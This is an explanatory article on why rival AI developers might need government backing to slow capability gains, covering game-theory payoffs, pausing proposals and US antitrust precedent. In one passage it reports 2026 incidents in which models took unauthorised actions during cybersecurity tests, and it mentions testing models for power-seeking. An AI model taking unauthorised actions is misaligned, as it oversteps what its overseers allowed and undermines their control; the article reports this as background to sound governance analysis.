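# Government backing for coordinated slowdowns among competing AI developers

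## Why rival AI developers might need a government in order to slow down

In a coordinated slowdown, several developers of artificial intelligence reduce the pace of capability gains together. A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable systems, and leaders and staff at several of them have said publicly that progress may outrun their ability to control the results. Yet a company that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival. Government backing is one proposed solution. A state could order every developer to slow down, exempt an agreement between them from antitrust law (which stops competitors from agreeing not to compete), or bring them together and help check that each keeps its word.

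### What slowing down means

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The debate is about what happens as they approach transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned of a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen much faster, according to the law firm CMS (2026).

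Much of the concern about pace comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little human involvement. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, though people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could turn a short head start into a long one, which makes racing more dangerous and gives a developer that stops alone more to lose.

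In a slowdown, which was called "pacing" in 2026, development continues at a lower speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up, and expected progress to still seem fast.

The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published on 22 March 2023. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The proposed pause was fairly narrow: the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that existing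 products could stay on the market and most AI research could continue. It suggested setting the limit at some amount of computation per training run.

Delaying a release is a much weaker step, because the developer can go on training its next model with the unreleased one's help. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Withholding the model from customers did not slow the laboratory, whose own researchers were already working with it. In a March poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, a figure that Anthropic thought somewhat too high.

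People who agree about the danger disagree about whether to pace AI development or pause it. Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026. The forecaster Lifland replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and that governments should use the time to negotiate an international deal.

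### The collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, explains why companies that would all prefer to be careful might still race. Suppose the first company to build a system earns the most from it. If one company trims its testing and safety research to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all kept their standards, but with riskier systems. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect.

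Drug companies also want to be first to market, but regulators, courts and buyers make safety failures expensive for them. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators lack good ways to measure the risk.

Some collective action problems benefit the public. In a price war, each company would prefer that everyone kept prices high, but each cuts its own anyway. Customers gain, and antitrust law exists partly to protect this kind of competition. A race that sacrifices safety is closer to pollution, where the companies' failure to cooperate hurts outsiders as well. A coordinated slowdown can resemble both an agreement to reduce pollution and an agreement to keep prices high, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

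The 2019 paper acknowledges some of its argument's limits. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and in many markets later entrants do better. Askell and colleagues also used "cooperating" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, with companies still free to compete on research. A slowdown would require companies to limit the research itself, so the temptation to cheat is probably larger. The antitrust scholar Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, extended the argument to pauses and added that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it ought to keep going.

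Companies sometimes pause on their own. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both were said to be working on new, more powerful models at the time. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that in November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A leading company can pause for a few weeks, or pause part of its work, without losing its position. The collective action problem arises when a pause is so long that rivals would overtake it.

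### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The numbers below represent how much each developer values the outcome, including profit, prestige and the risk of disaster.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma and say that racing "dominates" slowing.

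More trust would not help. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will slow. Following the formula in Askell and colleagues, slowing is rational for A only if

$$p \cdot a + (1-p) \cdot b > p \cdot c + (1-p) \cdot d$$

where $a$ is A's payoff when both slow, $b$ when A slows alone, $c$ when A races alone and $d$ when both race. With the numbers in the table, slowing is worth $1 + 2p$ and racing $2 + 2p$. Racing stays ahead by exactly 1 even if A is certain that B will slow. Something has to change the payoffs themselves.

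A **mandate** is a law or binding order that requires developers to slow or stop under stated conditions. Suppose a government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that races. Racing alone now yields 2 instead of 4, and racing together yields 0. A does better by slowing whether B slows (3 against 2) or races (1 against 0), and the same is true for B. Both developers end up with 3 and neither pays the penalty, so a company could sensibly ask for a law that binds it.

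Any expected penalty above 1 would stop racing from dominating here, but the expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught. A fine of 2 with a 40% chance of catching the racer is an expected penalty of only 0.8, so racing dominates again. A mandate therefore depends on verification, meaning ways for the parties (or, under a mandate, the state) to check that developers are keeping to the slowdown. Experience with industry self-regulation is consistent with this. Askell and colleagues observe that the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and suggest this may be because a federal regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

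**An antitrust safe harbor.** Without the penalty, the two developers could try to agree by contract to slow down. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk an antitrust case. Felstead lists what a company's lawyers would worry about: years of litigation, treble damages (three times the loss that the plaintiffs prove), follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even when federal enforcers choose not to. Suppose each developer puts the expected cost at 1.5, say a one-in-ten chance of losing 15. An agreement that both sides keep is then worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to each of them, which is less than the 2 they get from racing. They would refuse to sign even if they trusted each other completely.

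Companies' decisions here depend on their own estimate of the antitrust risk. Felstead (2025) argued in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that the possibility of antitrust action may deter cooperation even where the fear has little basis. An antitrust safe harbor is a rule that shields specified cooperation between competitors from antitrust liability, wholly or in part. In the example, a complete safe harbor brings the value of a kept agreement back to 3, but a developer that signs and then secretly races still gets 4. The safe harbor might reduce that temptation indirectly, since developers could write inspections and penalties into their contract without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

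**Government brokering.** The example so far assumes that each developer prefers winning the race alone to slowing down together. A company that fears the technology enough might prefer to slow down together. If the value of mutual slowing rises to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A now prefers to slow if B slows (5 against 4), but still prefers to race if B races (2 against 1). This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. If A thinks B will slow with probability $p$, slowing is worth $1 + 4p$ to A and racing is worth $2 + 2p$, so A should slow if $p$ is more than 50%.

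Here trust and verification can be enough without a penalty. Even the legal cost of 1.5 need not prevent a deal, because a kept agreement is still worth 3.5. But the confidence A needs depends on the payoffs. If slowing alone is worth 0 to A instead of 1, perhaps because B is close behind, A needs to be about 67% confident that B will slow down too. That confidence is also harder to reach with more rivals. If a company faces four others, each with an independent 80% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is only about 41%.

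Government brokering means that a government convenes developers or other states and helps them reach and verify an agreement, without first compelling them. It mainly affects $p$, because officials can carry assurances between companies that distrust each other, and inspectors can give each side better reason to believe the other.

Much therefore depends on whether developers value a joint slowdown at about 3 or about 5. Their public statements are weak evidence of which. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so, which is how a company in the stag hunt would behave. But a company that meant to race would also want its rivals to slow down, and could say the same thing.

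Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated choices can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose A and B choose again every few months, and each slows until it catches the other cheating, then races in every later round. A cheater gets 4 once and 2 in each round after that, while a developer in a working agreement gets 3 each time. If there is a three-in-four chance of a further round after each one, keeping the agreement is worth 12 in total and cheating is worth 10. If the chance is one in four, keeping it is worth 4 and cheating about 4.7. The break-even point is one half. This only works if cheating is detected, so brokers who improve verification could help here too. Askell and colleagues warned, though, that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round. Recursive self-improvement is the most obvious way progress could become that fast.

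The example also leaves out developers outside the deal. A third developer, perhaps in another country, keeps advancing while A and B slow down. How long A and B can sustain the slowdown depends on their lead, which is how many months of progress separate the developers covered by a slowdown from the nearest one outside it. A domestic mandate or safe harbor may not apply to that developer, and a government that wants to include it may have to negotiate with another state.

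The 2023 letter did not change these payoffs, and no developer paused in response. A year later, when the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. In 2026, requests came from inside the industry. Anthropic made one in a June essay. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government for help in a July statement, which Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's CEO then called for guardrails in an essay that Lotz (2026) covered on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign of a government-backed coordinated slowdown.

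## Why plans for the approach of transformative AI relied on government help

By the time AI developers asked for government help in 2026, people inside and outside the companies had spent years writing plans for the approach of transformative AI. An early plan included no role for governments. Later plans came to depend on government help because the people writing them doubted that companies would stay careful while rivals were close behind. They wrote much less about how anyone would persuade a government to step in.

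### From private promises to legal requirements

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The company feared a rush to build AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

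The promise needed no law or regulator, but it bound only OpenAI, which would have judged for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. It became less useful as the field grew, because one developer dropping out ends a race between two, but the leader in a field of five would still have three rivals after OpenAI joined it. OpenAI continued to cite the promise, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents it, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of giving the company good incentives. By April 2026 the promise had disappeared from the company's published principles (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that no one held the ring. That view is hard to reconcile with a promise to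 support a single leading project.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed something more ambitious, in which every frontier developer stops when any one of them finds a serious danger. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.
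2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

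A discovery would trigger this pause, whereas the Future of Life Institute's open letter of the same year called for a six-month pause regardless of test results.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways of running the scheme. In voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and face public pressure to stop if the results are bad. In a pausing agreement, they sign a contract with penalties, monitor each other, and take disputes to an arbitrator. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs separately with the same outside tester, which can tell the other developers about a failure and decides when work may resume. Required pausing is the only version in which the state takes charge. The law requires developers to hire an auditor and to pause after a failed test. A regulator alerts the other companies, investigates and fines those that break the rules, and decides when the pause ends.

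Alaga and Schuett favoured the mutual auditor for the near term because they thought it came closest to being both useful and achievable. A contract between developers might break antitrust law, and a developer could breach it and pay the penalty, since courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised. They still wanted the law to require pausing eventually, because a regulator could secure the most compliance and because they thought a democratic institution should have a say if a model threatened the public. They cautioned that laws take time, companies may lobby to weaken them, regulators may enforce them gently, and "dangerous capabilities" is hard to define in a way that lasts. Until a law was in place, they advised outsiders to keep up the pressure and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to make a pausing commitment a condition of membership.

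Alaga and Schuett left some of the scheme's hardest details for later, including how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be for its developer to stop as well. Developers could exploit both gaps. A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors back, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Developers might also keep improving their algorithms during the pause and then leap ahead when it ended.

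Parts of the paper are now out of date. In 2023, its authors knew of only one organisation, ARC Evals, that could serve as a mutual auditor, and of ready-made tests for only one danger, a model's tendency to seek power.

### What a company does while nobody else slows down

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a plan for a single company, a hypothetical responsible developer called Magma. Magma is at most a few months behind the frontier, and its only goal is to prevent AI systems, or people using them, from overpowering democratic governments. The plan assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

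Clymer most wanted a coordinated pause of more than about four months, but under the plan, Magma should first race to build more capable AI at close to full speed, until its systems make AI software research about three times faster than 2024 systems did. Clymer reasoned that models before that point are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that rivals would not join a slowdown because political will is low. Staying near the front also gives Magma better AI for safety research, more convincing demonstrations of danger, and more influence with governments.

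In the meantime, Magma should try to agree with other developers on what would trigger a slowdown. It should also bring in government agencies early to help protect its models from theft, because the agencies have spent years breaking into companies and know how attackers do it.

Once AI has sped up research threefold, Magma should always pause with its rivals if a successful pause looks plausible. Otherwise, it should keep going if it is unlikely to fall decisively behind, with the aim of handing the research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy as its human staff. If it is likely to fall decisively behind, Clymer recommends "self-destruction", in which Magma gives up its place in the race, puts its computing power and staff into safety research, and campaigns for governments to intervene. Sacrificing its own position makes Magma more credible to officials, who might otherwise suspect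 a trailing company of trying to hold back the leader.

Clymer held the last two recommendations weakly and called the threefold figure fairly arbitrary. Developers may already be near it, since the typical researcher in Anthropic's March 2026 poll reported a fourfold gain in output. But output is a different measure, because someone who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. A further weakness of the advice to drop out is that a company that expects to lose anyway gives up less by stopping, so stopping is weaker evidence of how worried it is.

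Anthropic is probably the real company most like Magma. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, as Alaga and Schuett noted, included commitments to pause training and deployment of models that failed the company's own assessments. Those commitments depended on what a model could do. Its 2026 statement about slowing down if others verifiably did so made its restraint depend on what its rivals did as well.

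### Plans that begin with governments

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the gloomy 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan in which governments act first. *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group did not think people could prevent superintelligence altogether, but thought they could delay it until the world was ready.

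The scenario's "Plan A" is a verified deal between the United States and China. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* likens it to an arms control treaty under which research on aligning and controlling AI continues. The deal would ban the very fast progress that could come from automated AI research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists its other main terms. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their methods, while those that serve customers could stay private. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, so that no project built an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, the computing capacity built since it began would be lost, for example through kill switches controlled by the rival.

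Publishing training methods would make cheating easier to spot, and kill switches on data centres would leave a cheat with less to gain. Both measures would therefore reduce the incentive to race, but they are far beyond what a company could arrange alone. No American developer could let China switch off its data centres without the US government's consent.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wanted the immediate pause partly to show China that the United States was serious, and he wanted the talks to aim for Plan A or a stricter "Plan S". In December 2026 he proposed that if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States should turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China while looking for ways to slow China down.

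Plan S comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the full text of a possible treaty. The treaty would delay superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it argues that racing is more dangerous.

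| Plan | What government would do | Trigger | Who acts first | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause | Nothing | A careful rival is close to AGI, typically with a better-than-even chance within two years | OpenAI | None given |
| Alaga and Schuett | Eventually require tests and pauses by law | A frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | The developer of that model | A shared auditor, a contract or public pressure |
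| Clymer | Help with security, regulate, and intervene if rivals will not pause | AI makes AI software research about three times faster | The company, together with rivals if they agree | Keep going, or drop out and campaign |
| Lifland | Negotiate and verify a deal with China | None: pause as soon as possible | Developers pause, then governments negotiate | Resume slowly and try to slow China |

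### The argument from short leads

The main argument for government help is that making a transformative system safe takes longer than a developer's lead over its nearest rival lasts. A developer that has spent its whole lead on safety work must either cut that work short or let the rival overtake it, unless the rival is held back too, and only a state can hold back a rival that refuses to cooperate.

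Lifland applied the same argument to countries. He thought that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. An order from Washington would therefore not be enough, because the United States would face the same problem as a single company but would have no higher authority to call on.

The argument depends heavily on how long the safety work takes. Alaga and Schuett envisioned pauses ending once developers understood a particular problem and had put safeguards in place. They did not expect American companies to pause long enough for China to catch up significantly, and they added that export controls on chips were holding Chinese companies back. If a few months are enough, a leading developer may be able to pause that long without losing its lead, and a treaty is unnecessary. Lifland read Amodei as believing that the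 right choices could make the risk very small with little international coordination, although Amodei had not said so outright. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei over pausing may be about whether the problem will take months or many years to solve.

AI might shorten the time needed for safety research. Clymer gave the example of AI making this research ten times faster for eight months, which would fit more than six years of research into that time. An eight-month lead would then seem ample, except that the rival's AI would speed up the rival's research too, so the lead might be gone before the eight months are up. Clymer also expected developers to waste much of AI's help, because few people had thought hard about how to evaluate safety work. Lifland called the companies' plans for automating safety work "nebulous", and did not believe the companies were only a year or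 two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

Rival companies that want to cooperate can also bind themselves without a state, through contracts or a shared auditor. Alaga and Schuett also suggested pressing cloud computing providers to write pauses into their terms of service, so that a developer that kept training would lose access to their computers. But contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and losing cloud access would not stop a developer with its own data centres.

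The help a careful developer needs from government therefore depends on its nearest rival. If the rival is in the same country and willing to slow down, help with reaching and verifying an agreement may be enough. If the rival is in the same country but unwilling, the developer needs the government to mandate a slowdown. If the rival is foreign, it needs the two governments to make a deal.

### Where consent was supposed to come from

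Even if the argument from short leads is right, it only shows that government help would be valuable. Someone still has to persuade the government and, in most versions of the proposal, the companies as well. Alaga and Schuett were sceptical that developers would sign a binding agreement to pause, and they left how to persuade them to later research. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that AGI companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Supporting a pause in a survey is much easier than carrying one out, which Alaga and Schuett acknowledged could cost a developer billions of dollars in revenue.

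They hoped support would grow with each failed test, and wrote that a single incident might cause enough public outcry to put real pressure on developers. But they warned that if frontier models were already failing such tests, policymakers would probably be alarmed anyway, and the pauses might add little. Warnings that came too early could also make people less likely to believe later ones.

Clymer also expected political will to rise as the danger grew. The plan prepares for that moment more than *Coordinated pausing* does, through demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving, frank public statements about the risks, and slowdown triggers agreed with rivals in advance. Clymer thought this preparation was necessary because governments might be willing to impose strict security measures only in the last two years before AI became extremely dangerous. A law drafted from scratch at that point could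 easily arrive too late.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei gave a similar account of Anthropic's experience. The company had expected AI to transform policy within a few years, but most policymakers judged the technology by what it could do at the time and saw no need for strict rules. Anthropic therefore asked for measures, such as transparency laws, that would reveal more about the risks or allow a faster response later. In his view, the security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found had since made the risks "undeniable". He now wanted mandatory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous releases, modeled on aviation safety. He said that harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, but that policymakers should not get ahead of the evidence.

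This is some evidence that a warning can change minds. Amodei saw policymakers becoming more open to action, although he worried that they were at least a year behind the technology. His account also suits his company, which kept building more capable models while it waited. Policymakers were mostly more open to testing and oversight, which fall well short of a slowdown. A warning can also strengthen the case for racing, because an official who learns that a model can find security flaws in critical systems may decide that the country needs the best such model first.

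Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected responses to the AI Futures Project's proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The loudest objection, and in some ways the best, was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. Evidence about the pace of progress might persuade an official who believes this, but no treaty design will.

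The planners can reasonably argue that recommending a policy is different from predicting that a government will adopt it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, told Axios that it was still good to "recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that would probably not listen. The group called its proposal Plan A because it was a recommendation. Political odds can also change quickly. Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of the chance that policymakers would adopt Plan A by the time he discussed it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Governments that suddenly want a deal will have to improvise if nobody has worked out the terms beforehand.

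That defence works best when nothing else in the plan depends on the government agreeing. But Clymer's Magma races first and hopes for a pause later. To use invented numbers, suppose that racing first is worth 10 if the pause comes and −5 if it never does, while a more cautious course is worth 2 either way. Racing first is then better only if the chance of a pause is above about 47%. Clymer had other reasons for racing, including better safety research, which would lower that threshold. A company following such a plan still needs to estimate how likely help is, and Clymer thought political will was low.

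Lifland's immediate pause carries a different risk. If the talks with China failed, American developers would resume work with a smaller lead, which would leave them less room to go slowly under Plan B.

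## What antitrust law says about rivals agreeing to slow down

Developers that cannot persuade a government to act might try to slow down by private agreement. In the United States, such an agreement would be subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". No court has decided how the law applies to a pause in AI development. The most useful precedents are cases about college football, engineers' fees and car exhausts.

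### How a Section 1 case works

A plaintiff first has to prove that separate companies made an agreement, which can be a signed contract or an informal understanding that a court infers from the companies' behaviour. Section 1 does not apply to a developer that stops training on its own initiative, or to rivals that see it stop and each independently decide to stop too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough for a lawsuit to proceed, and that plaintiffs must describe facts that suggest an actual agreement.

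The court then decides how closely to examine the agreement. Almost every business contract restrains trade somehow, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the Sherman Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement because of its type, without considering its benefits. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

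The choice between these two approaches often decides the case. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can respond by showing that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, but defendants usually win them. In a per se case, developers could not defend a pause by showing how dangerous their models were.

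A joint pause looks a lot like an output restriction, which Felstead defines as an agreement between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of products. Developers could reply that, unlike an oil cartel, which sells less oil to charge more for it, they would keep selling their existing models to anyone at the same prices. But companies also compete by improving their products, and AI subscribers are partly paying for the next model. A court could easily see an agreement to delay that model as an agreement to compete less.

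### Safety as a defence

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), two universities challenged the television plan of the NCAA, the body that runs American college sport. The plan limited how many football games could be televised, and the Supreme Court recognised that it restricted both output and price. But the Court declined to treat the plan as illegal per se, because a sports league cannot exist unless the competing teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. It applied the rule of reason instead, and the NCAA lost.

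Developers would want the same treatment for a pause. Felstead notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, which is certainly true of AI pauses. The comparison with sport is weaker, because football needs cooperation between rivals to exist, while AI companies have been producing frontier models without agreeing on a schedule. Developers would have to argue that producing *safe* frontier models requires cooperation, and that safe models are the product that matters.

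Another precedent is worse for AI developers who want to agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that stopped its members from competing on price for a job, and argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court was willing to assume that competition might sometimes encourage bad conduct, but held that this was no reason to eliminate it. Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, and the engineers could not reopen that decision in court.

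The main argument for a coordinated slowdown is that competition makes AI development dangerous, which is close to what the engineers argued. If developers get past the per se rule and argue that a pause makes their products safer, the plaintiffs can reply that each developer could have paused alone, which would have been less restrictive. The developers' natural answer is that a company pausing alone would lose its place to a less careful rival, but even if true, this amounts to arguing that competition is the problem.

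Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. This does not fully distinguish the engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. The design of the pause may distinguish it better. The engineers' rule covered both simple and complicated projects, whether or not a low price created any danger. A pause that begins only when a model fails an agreed safety test is tied much more closely to the risk.

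Courts have sometimes been more lenient towards professions that regulate themselves. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, lists three conditions for judging a profession's standard under the rule of reason: a professional body must issue it, it must not directly affect price or output, and it must address a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire. A shared method of testing models might meet these conditions, but an agreement to stop training probably would not, because it directly affects output.

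### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead applied Section 1 to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed.

| Version | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment in the US | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each decides alone | Little antitrust risk | Nobody has to stop |
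| Shared auditor | Indirectly | Uncertain, with a fair argument for the rule of reason | Developers might not sign up |
| Pausing agreement | Yes | Serious risk of per se illegality | Developers might breach it and pay the penalty |
| Legal requirement | No, each obeys the law | No violation | A government has to pass it |

With a shared auditor, no developer signs anything with a rival, but Felstead thought a court might still see a coordinated restriction, because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) supports that concern. The manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to restrict later, cheaper showings of its films, and each could see that the other seven had received it. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among the distributors without direct evidence that they had spoken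 to each other, because each knew that the plan depended on the others joining. A developer that signed up with a shared auditor would also know that the plan depended on its rivals joining.

The auditor would help the developers' case if it were independent and applied objective tests that left it no discretion. Executives could not then use the scheme to stop competing when it suited them. This is probably the best design available to developers without new legislation, but a general counsel who approved it would still be taking a considerable risk.

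Even a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. Felstead argued that OpenAI's Charter promise might have counted as one company's decision if OpenAI had promised only to stop competing. But OpenAI also promised to help the rival, which would presumably have had to accept that help, so carrying out the promise could have created an illegal agreement to restrict output, depending on the details.

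According to Felstead, the real problem is that the features that make a pause effective also provide evidence of an agreement. A developer wants its rivals to commit themselves in writing, but a plaintiff would start with that document. It also wants prompt notice when a rival's model fails a test, which means that competitors are exchanging sensitive information about unreleased products. Inspections show that the companies expected each other to comply, and penalties show that they considered themselves bound. Without these features, the companies would have a strong legal defence, but any of them could abandon the pause in secret.

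Companies can signal their intentions through public statements without signing anything, but this also carries legal risk. An offer that no rival accepts is not an agreement, so Section 1 does not cover it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, has a separate power to act against "unfair methods of competition", and it has used that power against companies that invited rivals to collude. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how it would end a price war if its main competitor cooperated. A statement that a company will slow down if its rivals do has a similar structure, although its purpose may be entirely different.

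### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal law or use their own states' antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and they bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC, as quoted by Felstead.

This makes it hard for an administration to reassure developers. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some idea of what would attract a case. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that even new guidance would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so a company also has to consider who will be in office by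 then.

Treble damages add up quickly when a service has many subscribers. To use invented numbers, suppose 30 million people pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a jury decides that a year-long slowdown made it worth $1 a month less to each of them. Their loss is $360 million, and trebling it makes the award $1.08 billion. Under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a company that pays more than its share of an award cannot make the other conspirators contribute, so one developer could have to pay for all of them. Plaintiffs would have difficulty proving how good a model would have been without the slowdown, which helps the defendants, but perhaps only after years of litigation.

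### Asking a government and obeying one

Developers face much less antitrust risk when they ask a government to slow everyone down. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit companies from jointly seeking government action, even if their aim is to weaken competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. The main exception is for sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits filed to burden a rival.

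The protection covers only the request. If developers jointly asked Congress for a mandate and also agreed to slow down until Congress acted, plaintiffs could still challenge the agreement to slow down. The Court also said in *Pennington* that a trial judge may let a jury hear about lobbying when it helps explain the purpose of other conduct.

A developer that obeys a binding order has not conspired with anyone. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at a certain level of capability. State governments can also protect companies from federal antitrust law. This doctrine began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Californian scheme to limit raisin sales. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private companies receive this protection only if the state clearly expresses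 a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what the companies do. California therefore could not protect developers just by authorising them to pause together and leaving them to work out the terms.

Informal approval from federal officials gives much less protection. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and gone along with them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that this gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant it. AI developers might be in the same position if the White House encouraged them to slow down without a law that permitted it. The federal government probably wouldn't sue over an arrangement it had requested, but a state or a subscriber still could.

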